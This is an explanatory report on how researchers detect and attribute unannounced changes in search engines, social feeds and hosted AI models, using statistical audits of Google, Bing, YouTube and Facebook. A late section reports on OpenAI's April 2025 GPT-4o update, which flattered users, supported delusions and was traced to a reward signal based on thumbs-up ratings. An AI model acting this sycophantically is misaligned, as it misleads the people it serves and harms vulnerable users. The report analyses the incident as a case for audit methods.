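The largest change in the audit was on Bing, where the 95th percentile of affiliate links fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Microsoft publishes less about Bing's ranking updates than Google does about its own, and Bevendorff and colleagues could not explain the fall. They suggest that Bing may have cracked down on affiliate spam, or benefited by accident when Google's updates caused some pages to disappear.

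Google's updates could have changed Bing's results by accident, since a spam site that loses its visitors from Google may shut down and so vanish from Bing as well. The large number of defunct spam sites fits this explanation, though it doesn't show that Google's updates caused them to shut down. An auditor could partly separate this explanation from a change in Bing's ranking by revisiting the addresses that dropped out of Bing's results. Bing probably changed its ranking if most of the pages are still online, but if most are dead, the web itself changed.

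For most results, the change was also smaller than the 70% figure suggests. Suppose 6% of an engine's results have 60 affiliate links each and no other result has more than 20. The 95th percentile is 60. If a third of those heavy pages disappear, the remaining ones make up only 4% of the results, and the 95th percentile falls to 20 or less. Losing 2% of the pages has cut the measure by at least two thirds. Something like this may have happened on Bing, where about one page in ten had more than 40 affiliate links. When the researchers left those pages out, the fall was smaller but still visible. The number of pages with one to ten affiliate links fell by only a fifth, from almost 20,000 per collection to about 16,000.

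Bing's fall also makes Bing less reliable as a comparison series. In autumn 2022, Bing's count was rising while Google's fell, so a difference-in-differences calculation would show a large reduction in spam from Google's updates. From February to August 2023, Bing's count had a very large fall and Google's a smaller one, so the same calculation would show that Google's updates had increased affiliate spam. An auditor who had data only from those months, and saw only the final estimate, could not tell that the result came from Bing.

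### Heavy turnover and steady averages

Robertson and colleagues covered a much wider range of subjects than product reviews, using 1.4 million queries taken from social media posts that linked to a page of search results. Many of the posts urged readers to look something up, and the subjects ranged from music and sport to vaccine conspiracies. The researchers collected Google's first page of results for every query in three waves, which started on 16 October 2023, 10 March 2024 and 21 September 2024.

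Most of the URLs in the results changed between waves, but average domain quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.01 over the whole study. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates in that time, and Robertson and colleagues conclude that these did not greatly affect average quality. When they compared each query with itself over time, the rise was only about 0.005. The rest presumably came from changes in which results pages contained a site with a quality score.

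The change in quality for a single query had a standard deviation of 0.064, more than ten times the small average gain, so many queries got noticeably better or worse results. The share of queries that returned a page with an average quality of 0.5 or less fell by about a quarter, from 0.83% in the first wave to 0.72% in the second and 0.63% in the third. A reader could reasonably conclude that the typical search changed little but that Google made real progress against misinformation.

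Neither of them could show which update was responsible. Two of the three waves began during rollouts. By Google's dates, one started about three days before the October 2023 core update finished, and the other started five days into the March 2024 core update. The "before" measurement for the March update may therefore include part of its effect. The researchers also queried only Google, so they had no comparison series to show how much of the improvement came from changes in the web.

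### The vanished warning banners

Robertson and colleagues collected these pages for a different purpose, to study the warnings that Google sometimes puts above its results. One of them, the low-quality banner, begins "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and tells users that some results may not be reliable. Google announced it in 2022 but explained little about when it would appear. Of the 1.4 million queries, 301 produced the banner in the first wave, 221 in the second, and none in the third.

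In August 2024, before the third wave, the researchers tried to test how sensitive the banners were to small changes in a query. They took the 301 queries from the first wave, made the nouns plural, introduced typing errors, and added or removed quotation marks. None of the queries produced a low-quality banner. The researchers first suspected a problem with their location, so they repeated the searches on computers on the east and west coasts of the United States, and again got none.

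This audit had an unusually good measure of ordinary churn. Over 17 days in June 2024, the researchers had searched for the same 301 queries 73 times, usually four to five hours apart. On average, 3.2% of the queries that had a banner in one round had lost it by the next. For example, the query "mrna prions", which brought up anti-vaccine articles, had a banner in 56 of the 73 rounds. But 40 queries had one in every round. Ordinary churn can't explain why the banners on those queries and all the others disappeared together and stayed absent in September across 1.4 million queries.

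The cause is much less clear. Google's August 2024 core update, which started on the 15th, may have removed the unreliable results, leaving nothing to warn about. The dates alone are weak support for this. The dense collection ended on 24 June and the researchers noticed the missing banners sometime in August, so Google could have switched them off on any day in between. The researchers therefore looked for signs that the results themselves had improved.

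Their first check used the 375 queries that had shown a low-quality banner in either of the first two waves. Of these, 130 had a banner in both. Compared query by query, this group's results rose in average quality by 0.035 between the first and second waves, while the banners were still there, then fell by 0.022 by the third wave, when the banners were gone. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. But among the roughly 67 queries that had a banner only in the second wave, quality rose by 0.072 between the second and third waves.

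Another check compared the results from March, June and August 2024 for the original 301 queries. Average quality fell from 0.52 in March to 0.44 in June, then rose slightly to 0.47 in August. These averages are uncertain because 81% to 90% of the domains had no quality label and the researchers excluded them, so the score for a page of ten results may depend on only one or two of them.

If 85% of the domains have no label and the labelled ones average 0.47, the true average could be anywhere from 0.07, if every unlabelled site deserved a zero, to 0.92, if they all deserved a one. Neither extreme is plausible, but an update that replaced bad unlabelled sites with good unlabelled ones could have improved the results a lot without changing the score. Nearly half of the 301 queries also seem to have come from a single campaign, a network of websites about the "Children's Immortality Project",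 so the evidence is less varied than it would be with 301 unrelated queries.

A better check didn't use quality scores. For 25 queries, the researchers had found one web address that was in the June results every time the banner appeared and never without it. In August, eight of these queries still returned such an address, but none of the eight showed a banner. Improved results therefore can't be the whole explanation for the banners' disappearance. This evidence comes from only eight queries, but it doesn't depend on the missing labels.

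The researchers also considered whether Google had merged the low-quality banner into one that says there aren't many good matches for the search. If so, that second banner should have become more common. In August it appeared for 38 of the queries, fewer than in any of the 73 June rounds, where the lowest count was 41.

The results for these queries changed less between June and August than between March and June. The average Jaccard index was 0.31 between June and August and 0.27 between March and June, while rank-biased overlap was 0.37 and 0.27, respectively. These figures show no sign of an unusually large change in August, although Robertson and colleagues write that the core update had a significant effect on the results.

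The overlap figures also don't prove that the update did little. The gap from June to August was probably shorter than the gap from March to June, which would raise the overlap by itself. The earlier period also included most of the March core update, so it can't serve as a baseline. The August update finished on 3 September, so any results collected in August predate the end of the rollout. A fair test would have compared the same queries across an equally long period without an update.

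The evidence is against the idea that better results made the banners unnecessary. Williams (2025), one of the researchers, says in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google’s Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* that the analysis ruled this out, which goes a little further than the data allow. Williams also notes that Google made no announcement, and writes, "We do not know why Google removed these banners." The simplest guess is that Google turned off a feature, which it could do on any day without changing the ranking. If so, the core update that month may have been unrelated.

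### More abortion clinics on the map

In the autumn of 2019, Mejova, Gracyk and Robertson ran an audit with a much more direct standard of quality. *Googling for Abortion* (2022) examined what a woman in the United States would see if she searched for an abortion provider. The researchers ran ten queries, such as "abortion clinic near me" and "free abortion", from 467 locations every Monday for 14 weeks. They studied only the map results, a box that shows up to three local businesses.

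They classified each business by checking it against existing lists of clinics and examining its website. They mainly distinguished abortion clinics from crisis pregnancy centres, which offer counselling and sometimes ultrasounds but try to dissuade women from having an abortion. The two can be hard to tell apart online, since some centres describe abortion at length and mention only in small print that they don't perform it. Over the whole period, 79.4% of the map results were abortion clinics and 6.9% were crisis pregnancy centres. Classifying results this way is more useful than measuring link counts or domain scores, because it shows whether the business offers what the searcher is looking for.

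The researchers compared each collection with the next using a chi-square test, which measures how far the mix of business types on two dates differs from what one would expect if the mix had stayed the same. The first four collections were fairly stable. Then, between 28 October and 11 November, the proportion of abortion clinics rose by about 5% (p < 0.001).

Google had announced on 25 October that it was using BERT, a language model, to interpret queries. Mejova and colleagues suggest that BERT may have caused the improvement. In support, they note that results improved most in states with few abortion clinics for their population, where searches returned an average of 1.27 more clinic results and 0.37 fewer results for crisis pregnancy centres. In the other states, searches returned 0.73 more clinic results, and the number of crisis pregnancy centres hardly changed. They call the link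 to BERT speculation because they couldn't see inside Google's systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that BERT caused the change. Google's announcement of BERT, *Understanding searches better than ever before*, says the model would help most with long, conversational queries and those in which small words like "for" and "to" matter to the meaning. Most of the audit's queries were two to four words long and did not depend on such words. The announcement describes changes to ordinary rankings and featured snippets (short extracts shown above the results) but does not mention the map. The timing also doesn't quite fit, because the results collected on 28 October, three days after the announcement, still looked like the earlier ones.

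Another Google change fits the jump much better. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms Nov. 2019 Local Search Update* (2019), Google began using neural matching for local results in early November, which lets them include businesses whose names and descriptions don't contain the query's words. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) had first reported unusual movement in local rankings on 7 November. That date falls between the two collections where the jump occurred, and the update affected the kind of result the audit measured.

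Neural matching could plausibly have favoured abortion clinics. In the data of Mejova and colleagues, the word "abortion" was slightly more common in the names of crisis pregnancy centres than in those of abortion clinics, many of which have names without it, such as Planned Parenthood. A system that relied less on matching words would reduce the advantage this gave the centres. The larger gain in states with few clinics fits this explanation at least as well as one based on BERT, so it doesn't help decide between them.

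The results may also have changed because the business listings did. During the study, 217 businesses, including 188 abortion clinics, changed the category under which Google listed them. Most of the switches happened in October. Business owners choose these categories and users can edit them, so the information Google was ranking had changed, and perhaps its ranking method had too.

The very small p-value also overstates the evidence of an unusual change in those two weeks. The test treated 16,254 map results as independent, but the same few hundred clinics appeared repeatedly in results for neighbouring locations and similar queries. A cruder but safer test uses the other dates as placebo dates. Fourteen collections give 13 consecutive pairs. If the jump in early November was the largest of the 13, the probability of the largest falling on that pair by chance is 1 in 13, or about 0.08.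 That is suggestive, and independent reports of a local update at the same time make it considerably more convincing.

### AI Overviews before and after a new model

Comparable academic audits of the 2025 and 2026 core updates are hard to find. The closest recent case is a test of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above many of its results, before and after a named change to the model that writes them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to check 4,326 Google searches against SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The share of correct answers rose from 85% in October, when Google was using Gemini 2, to 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

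With thousands of questions, random error in that difference is about one percentage point or less, so accuracy on these questions almost certainly improved. Oumi also checked whether the web pages linked in each answer supported it. The Decoder reports that 37% of the correct answers could not be confirmed from their links in October, rising to 56% in February. About 54% of all answers were therefore both correct and supported in October ($0.85 \times 0.63$), compared with 40% in February ($0.91 \times 0.44$). After the upgrade, users were more likely to get a correct answer but less likely to get one they could confirm from the links. Google said that the study had "serious holes".

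It is uncertain whether Gemini 3 caused either change. There were only two rounds, about four months apart, and Google's December 2025 core update took place between them. Since an AI Overview draws on pages the search engine finds, a ranking change could affect both the answers and the links. It is also unclear how many of the answers the upgrade affected. The New York Times text quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* says that in October Gemini 2 answered "the most complex questions", which suggests that a different model may have answered the simpler ones.

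## When a shift coincides with an update, how can other causes be ruled out?

Google and other platforms change their systems so often that almost any shift in results will happen close to an update. To test whether the update caused the shift, researchers work out what else should have happened if it did, then check whether it happened. They have done this for changes in news traffic, YouTube recommendations, reactions on Facebook and citations in AI Overviews, and in two of these cases the most obvious explanation was mostly wrong.

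### A drop in news traffic in August 2024

Google's August 2024 core update ran from 15 August to 3 September. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found that traffic to large news sites dropped that August. To study whether AI was taking readers away from publishers, they used estimates of daily visits to 30 sites, including CNN and the BBC, from October 2022 to July 2025. They used change-point detection to date the drop rather than assuming a date.

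They first removed weekly and yearly patterns, then ran an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) on what remained. PELT assumes that a series stays around one average level until it jumps to another. It measures a segment's misfit by adding up the squared distances between each day's value and the segment's average. Every extra break improves the fit, so PELT adds a fixed penalty for each one and searches for the set of breaks with the lowest total of misfit and penalties.

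Suppose daily visits over eight days are 10, 11, 10, 9, 7, 6, 7 and 8 million. With no break, the average is 8.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 22. With a break after the fourth day, the averages are 10 and 7 and the squared distances add up to 4. If the penalty is 5 per break, the total for one break is 4 + 5 = 9, compared with 22 for none. The best pair of breaks lowers the sum only to about 2.7, for a total of 12.7, so PELT reports one break.

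A long series has far too many combinations of dates to try them all, so PELT works forward one day at a time:

$$F(t) = \min_{s<t}\left[F(s) + C(s,t) + \beta\right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the lowest total for the first $t$ days, $s$ is a candidate for the last break, $C(s,t)$ is the sum of squared distances from day $s+1$ to day $t$, and $\beta$ is the penalty. Setting $F(0) = -\beta$ removes the penalty for the first segment. To save time, PELT permanently drops $s$ if $F(s) + C(s,t)$ is at least as large as $F(t)$. This doesn't change the answer, because a last break at $t$ will do at least as well as one at $s$ on every later day. However, the number of breaks PELT finds depends on the penalty, and it fits a slow decline as a series of steps.

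PELT put the August break on the 12th, three days before the core update started. That gap may be within the method's margin of error, but there was also an upward break on 13 July. Zhao and Berman's regression coefficients imply that traffic was about 1% below its seasonal norm before 13 July, roughly 10% above it for the next month, and about 1% below it again after 12 August. By this measure, the August break was the end of a surge. News events may have caused the surge, since a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July and the Paris Olympics closed on 11 August.

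Zhao and Berman also compared the news sites with the 100 most visited retail sites over six months on either side of the break. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison sites and the earlier dates:

$$\hat{\tau} = \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{news}}^{\text{after}} - \sum_t \lambda_t Y_{\text{news},t}\right) - \sum_i \omega_i\left(\bar{Y}_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_t \lambda_t Y_{i,t}\right)$$

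$Y$ is the logarithm of daily traffic, and a bar marks an average over the days after the break. The method chooses the site weights, $\omega_i$, so that the weighted retail average moved in parallel with news traffic before the break. If news traffic had been falling by 1% a month while one retailer's traffic grew by 1% and another's shrank by 2%, the second retailer would get twice the weight of the first. The day weights, $\lambda_t$, are larger for the days before the break that best match the retail sites' traffic after it.

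The result was a 13.2% fall in news traffic relative to retail, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 18%. The ordinary method, which uses equal weights, gave 8%. Both figures depend on retail traffic, and the six months after August include Black Friday and Christmas, when retail traffic rises and news traffic looks weaker by comparison. The data also cover August 2023, so repeating the calculation for that month would show how much of the fall recurs every year.

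The researchers also tested four placebo dates and found no significant drop at any of them. This offers only limited reassurance, because PELT had selected its dates for their large shifts. Two of the placebo dates, 8 March and 19 November 2024, happened to fall during core updates, which is slight evidence that such updates don't usually change total news traffic much.

Zhao and Berman's most useful check of the core update was to compare visits from Google with direct visits, in which people type the address or use a bookmark. An update changes a site's position in Google's results, so any visits lost to it should mostly be visits from Google. In data on American desktop users, visits from Google showed no sudden fall around August, while direct visits declined. A second source that included phones showed the same pattern for search engines in general. They conclude that a ranking change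 is unlikely to explain the drop on its own. Google may still have moved readers from one of the 30 sites to another, but most of the total decline must have another cause.

### Nine core updates as outside shocks

Calzada, Duch-Brown and Gil (2023), in *Do Search Engines Increase Concentration in Media Markets?*, studied how many visitors a news site loses when it ranks for fewer searches. A simple comparison of rankings and traffic can't isolate this effect, because a site that covers a big story well may gain both rankings and readers. They therefore used nine core updates from 2018 to 2020 as an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

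Their data covered 606 news outlets in 15 European countries. For each outlet they had the daily number of search terms that put it in Google's top ten, and its daily visits from search engines. In its simplest form, the method divides one change by another:

$$\text{effect of rankings on visits} = \frac{\text{change in visits in update weeks}}{\text{change in top-ten terms in update weeks}}$$

This ratio measures the effect only if the updates change the number of top-ten terms and affect visits only through that change. The timing of the updates must also be unrelated to anything else that affects news traffic.

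The last condition is doubtful, since an outlet that slips from first place to ninth stays in the top ten but loses clicks. The timing condition is hard to check because core updates are global. Every outlet was exposed, so Calzada and colleagues could only compare the week after each launch with other weeks. They had hundreds of outlets but only nine updates, and one of those, in May 2020, came during the first wave of the pandemic, when news traffic was far from normal.

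The results suggest that something besides rankings affected search visits. An outlet with 1% more top-ten terms was estimated to have 0.09% more search visits without the instrument and 6.6% more with it. The second estimate may be so large partly because it divides the change in visits by the change in the number of terms, which was well under 1% on average. If the number of top-ten terms fell by 0.3% in update weeks and visits happened to be 2% lower because the news was dull, the ratio would be 6.7 even if rankings had no effect.

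The same 1% increase in top-ten terms also raised total desktop visits by 3.7%. Search visits alone could account for that increase only if search supplied 56% of an outlet's traffic, but Calzada and colleagues put its share in the European Union at 35%. In Greece and the United Kingdom, the estimates showed more top-ten terms leading to fewer search visits, the opposite of the expected effect.

The updates also changed the number of top-ten terms in different directions. The March 2019 update reduced it the most, while the June and September 2019 updates increased it. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat core updates as repeats of the same treatment and use their average effect to predict the effect of the next one.

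The study's comparison with other search engines is more convincing, because a slow news week should reduce visits from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo alike, while a Google update directly changes only Google's ranking. Relative to the other engines, visits from Google became about 2% less concentrated on the largest outlets in the month of an update, then more concentrated two months later.

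### YouTube's conspiracy videos

On 25 January 2019, YouTube promised to recommend fewer harmful videos. Buntain and colleagues looked for the consequences on Twitter and Reddit, using an interrupted time series of links posted there, with mainstream news videos for comparison. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid audited the recommendations themselves in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020).

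Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, researchers took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, for a total of more than 8 million recommendations. A text classifier used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to estimate whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In a test against human judgment, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

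The estimated share of conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018. It began to fall steadily only in April, more than two months after the announcement, reached a low of 3% around the start of June, and then partly recovered. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations from popular videos, the share at the end of the study was only 40% lower than at the time of the announcement.

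This audit had no comparison group, so the falling total could reflect a drop in the supply of conspiracy videos. The pattern across channels makes that less likely. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April supplied less than 0.5% afterwards, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Fading interest in conspiracies is unlikely to explain both changes, so YouTube had probably started to treat some channels differently.

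The direct audit also shows that a significant result in an interrupted time series can reveal little about when a change began. Buntain and colleagues allowed the trend to bend only on 25 January. Their model fits one line from that date onwards, so a series that stays flat until April and then falls will still have a negative slope. When they tested the model on the recommendation data from Faddoul and colleagues, they found a significant decline after 25 January. The decline was real, but the model could not have shown that it began in April.

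The dates support some of their results better than others. Links to conspiracy videos on Twitter and Reddit fell clearly in April, as did YouTube's recommendations of those videos. Another research group had found that recommendations of a set of politically extreme channels fell in mid-February, from 7.8% of the total to 0.4%. But links to those channels' videos didn't visibly fall until mid-May. Links can keep circulating after YouTube stops promoting a video, though three months is a long delay.

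The fall in links to conspiracy videos could also have come from how Buntain and colleagues chose which videos to count. They took their list from the recommendation audit, so it included only videos that YouTube had recommended often. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could join the list. People tend to share new videos, so links to the listed ones could have fallen even if people were sharing as many conspiracy videos as before. When Buntain and colleagues instead counted links to all videos from 80 channels that specialised in conspiracies, the number did not fall, and on Reddit it rose by about 16%.

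### News on Facebook from 2021 to 2024

Facebook presented almost the opposite problem, because there were far too many possible dates. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found 399 relevant policy announcements between 2016 and 2025, or about one every eight days. An announcement also doesn't reliably show when a change took effect.

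The researchers therefore looked for breaks first and matched them to announcements afterwards. They collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations, with 7.9 billion reactions such as likes, and compared each outlet's reactions with its usual level. They then applied BEAST, which considers many combinations of breaks and trends and gives more weight to those that explain the data better. Unlike PELT, it yields a range of plausible dates for each break. They found eleven breaks, seven of them from March 2021 onwards. Shortly before that month, Facebook had announced that it would test showing people less political content.

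Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. A drop in posting by the outlets is an unlikely cause, because the number of posts stayed fairly stable and its weekly changes had almost no correlation with those in reactions. A general loss of interest in news also seems less likely, because the outlets' own websites did not lose visitors in the same way.

Talaga and colleagues compared the news pages with 21 large pages unrelated to news, including Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Before 2021, reactions to the two groups had moved roughly in proportion, and their trends did not differ significantly in a formal test. After that they diverged sharply, and reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. This makes a general decline in Facebook use an unlikely explanation. But like the news videos in the YouTube study, these pages may have filled space that the policy freed. The fall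 in news reactions relative to these pages, about 88%, therefore probably overstates the loss.

The dates are the weakest part of the argument. One of the two significant drops came at a break in April 2022, with a plausible range from 14 March to 22 May. Talaga and colleagues match it to two Facebook announcements, one on 24 May that it was extending the policy to more users, and one on 24 July that it had applied the policy worldwide. Both came after the range ended. Facebook may well have made the changes before it announced them, as the researchers argue. However, if a break can come before or after its matching announcement, the timing can hardly count against any explanation. With one announcement every eight days, a ten-week range would contain eight or nine on average. Talaga and colleagues accept that they can't link the effects to single changes, and interpret their estimates as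 the combined effect of changes made around the same time.

The end of the policy provides better evidence. Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would stop demoting political content, and average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193 after the last break. Users tiring of news or moving to TikTok would not explain a sudden recovery. But the timing matches only roughly, since the best estimate for the break is 9 December, a month before the announcement and a month after a presidential election. The recovery was also limited to low- and medium-quality outlets. Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that Facebook's policy reduced the visibility of news, but it is unclear how much any one step contributed.

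### Citations in AI Overviews after 31 August 2026

On 31 August 2026, Google gave every website a way to keep its pages out of AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) examined whether sites used it. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred it from archived results pages.

For each of 11,751 search terms, Liu had one results page from before 31 August, one from the first week after, and one from between 2 and 19 November. Sites in the top ten of the ordinary results were 4.2 percentage points less likely to appear among an AI Overview's sources in the first week than before 31 August, but by November the rate was 3.5 points higher than before 31 August. On its own, the first-week drop looks very much like sites leaving as soon as they could.

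If sites had left, those that had already tried to keep AI companies away should have left first. Liu compared 22,000 sites that publish instructions telling AI companies' crawlers to stay out with 180,000 sites that have no such instructions. Among discussion sites, Reddit, which blocks AI crawlers, fell from 51% to 43% and was back at 52% in November. Quora and Medium, which don't block Google's AI training, fell at least as much. Amazon fell from 60% to 25%, and eBay and Home Depot, which had different blocking policies, fell just as far. The decline depended on the kind of site, not on whether it had told AI crawlers to stay out.

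Liu also had a known withdrawal for comparison. Zyppy, a search-marketing firm, announced that it had used the opt-out setting from 1 to 29 September. Shortly before 31 August, Google cited Zyppy on six of the ten AI Overview pages where the firm ranked in the top ten. During the opt-out, Google cited it on none of the seven where it still ranked. Citations of Amazon and Reddit fell but did not stop. In a separate set of records, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the sites that block AI crawlers at the end of the first week.

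Liu concludes that Google had changed how it chose sources in September. An auditor who knew only about the opt-out, which Google had announced, could easily have blamed that instead. The start date is less certain than the change itself, since the data provider captured each search term only every six to ten weeks. The "before" page could date from July, and Google may have changed its choices at any time after that. The November figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a core update began rolling out on the 10th, partway through the last round of captures.

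The comparison between sites that block AI crawlers and those that don't could also have been misleading. When Liu counted every observation equally, the citation rate of sites that block Google's AI training fell by 2.6 points relative to sites that block nothing, a statistically significant difference. Three huge sites, Amazon, Reddit and the medical archive PubMed Central, accounted for almost all of it. Without them, the difference was only 0.23 points, well within the margin of error. When Liu limited how much any one domain could count, the blocking sites gained 1.1 points, though they had already been gaining slightly before August.

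The short descriptions under ordinary search results helped distinguish the new setting from an older way of opting out of AI Overviews. Before 2026, a site could opt out by telling Google not to show any text from its pages, which also removed those descriptions. TreasuryDirect, a US government site, lost its descriptions and citations together, so it had probably used the old method. Reuters kept its descriptions but had no citations on the 108 pages where it ranked in November. That fits the new setting, although Reuters has not said whether it used the setting.

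### Comparison groups, specific outcomes and timing

Precise timing can't separate two changes that happen on the same day. On 15 August 2024, when the core update began, Google also extended AI Overviews to six more countries. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) measured the expansion's effect on Reddit, using Reddit's adult communities as a comparison group. Those communities can appear in ordinary search results, but Google bars them from AI Overviews. Daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones.

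The comparison removes the effect of the core update only if the update helped both groups equally. If it favoured the other communities over the adult ones, the result would look like an effect of AI Overviews. To separate the two changes further, a researcher would need an outcome that only one of them should affect, such as clicks on links inside AI Overviews. Clicks on ordinary results would be less useful, because an AI Overview can reduce them without any change in ranking.

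Timing is more useful for ruling out a cause than for confirming one. A shift that clearly predates an update is strong evidence that the update didn't cause it, provided that the shift's date is precise and the platform didn't start rolling out the update early. If the platform changes something every week, a shift that coincides with an update is much weaker evidence that the update caused it.

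These checks are stricter if the auditor chooses them before collecting the second round. For example, if a core update caused a fall in spam on Google, the fall should start during the rollout window, and there should be no matching fall in Bing's results for the same queries at that time. The spam pages should also still be online but rank lower on Google.

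## What has changed without notice in hosted AI models, and how did it come to light?

Audits of search engines can start from a public list of updates. For hosted models, the best evidence of silent changes comes from a few incidents that the provider later explained, with dates and causes. These accounts show what an auditor would have had to find. They are a biased sample, because in each case the answers got bad enough for users to complain, and a provider that lowered quality without anyone noticing would have had little reason to write about it.

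### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one, and finished the next day. The name stayed the same, as it had through earlier updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates since the model's launch in May 2024. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

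The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported that it praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days and decided on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

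An auditor who sent queries to ChatGPT every Wednesday would have missed these changes, because the 23 April round came a day before the update and the old model was back by the 30 April round. An auditor who sent them daily would have caught the changes, but would have had to work out that Friday's shift came from a new model and Monday morning's partly from a new prompt.

The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called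 this an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, so even with all its records, OpenAI could not immediately name a single cause.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, but none of its standard evaluations tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and stated preferences, and a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on those. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' response was positive.

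OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a detailed one on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. This was fast compared with the other incidents. It probably helped that all ChatGPT users got the same new model within two days, and that the symptom was easy to recognise and post online.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's problems that summer were much harder to recognise. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's 17 September report, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude models. Anthropic runs these models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own software.

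The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and the share rose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, later messages in that conversation usually did too.

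About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The rate per request could still have been low. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

This fault would have been very hard to catch from outside in its first three weeks. An auditor who sent 100 separate queries a day would have had fewer than one a day misrouted on average, and a misrouted query could still get a decent answer. The auditor would also have had to test the right endpoint. Customers can reach Sonnet 4 through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as through Anthropic, and the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Two auditors testing "Claude Sonnet 4" through different endpoints on 31 August could therefore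 have reached opposite conclusions, each correct for the endpoint tested.

The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers with Google's chips, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users found Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It would have been the easiest of the three faults for an auditor to find, since a program can search saved English answers for characters from other writing systems. Anthropic has since added a check of this kind to its release process.

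The third fault was in how the servers choose the next token. They set aside the unlikely candidates, then pick one of the rest at random. To find the most likely tokens quickly on Google's chips, Anthropic used an approximate method. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter, but in some conditions it dropped the most likely token. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97% after "The capital of France is" and the server drops "Paris", it has to pick from tokens that share the other 3%, and the answer will probably be strange or wrong.

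Numerical precision also contributed. The model computed probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) converted some steps to 32 bits, so two parts of the calculation could disagree about which token was most likely. Anthropic saw tokens go missing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed the deeper fault in the approximate method, which affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

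The fault depended on factors unrelated to the prompt, including how many requests the server was processing together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An auditor would have had to repeat each query many times and look for a small proportion of bad answers. With only one try per query, the bad answers would have looked like ordinary variation.

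Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. It later posted a series of notices on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). On 9 September it wrote that it had fixed two faults, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. On 12 September it said it had found the root causes of all the reported problems, and five days later it published the full report. According to the 9 September notice, the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be fair for the whole month, but not for the worst hour, when the fault affected about one request in six.

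Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline. Part of the reason, according to the original report as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that makes an error and then corrects it still passes a coding test that checks only whether the finished program runs, though a user watching it work would see the error. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Outside auditors avoid this limit because they write the queries themselves and can read every answer.

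The repair also changed the outputs. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and warned that this might slightly change which tokens remain candidates for selection. An auditor who compared Claude's answers from July and October could therefore have detected a real difference even though every fault had been fixed.

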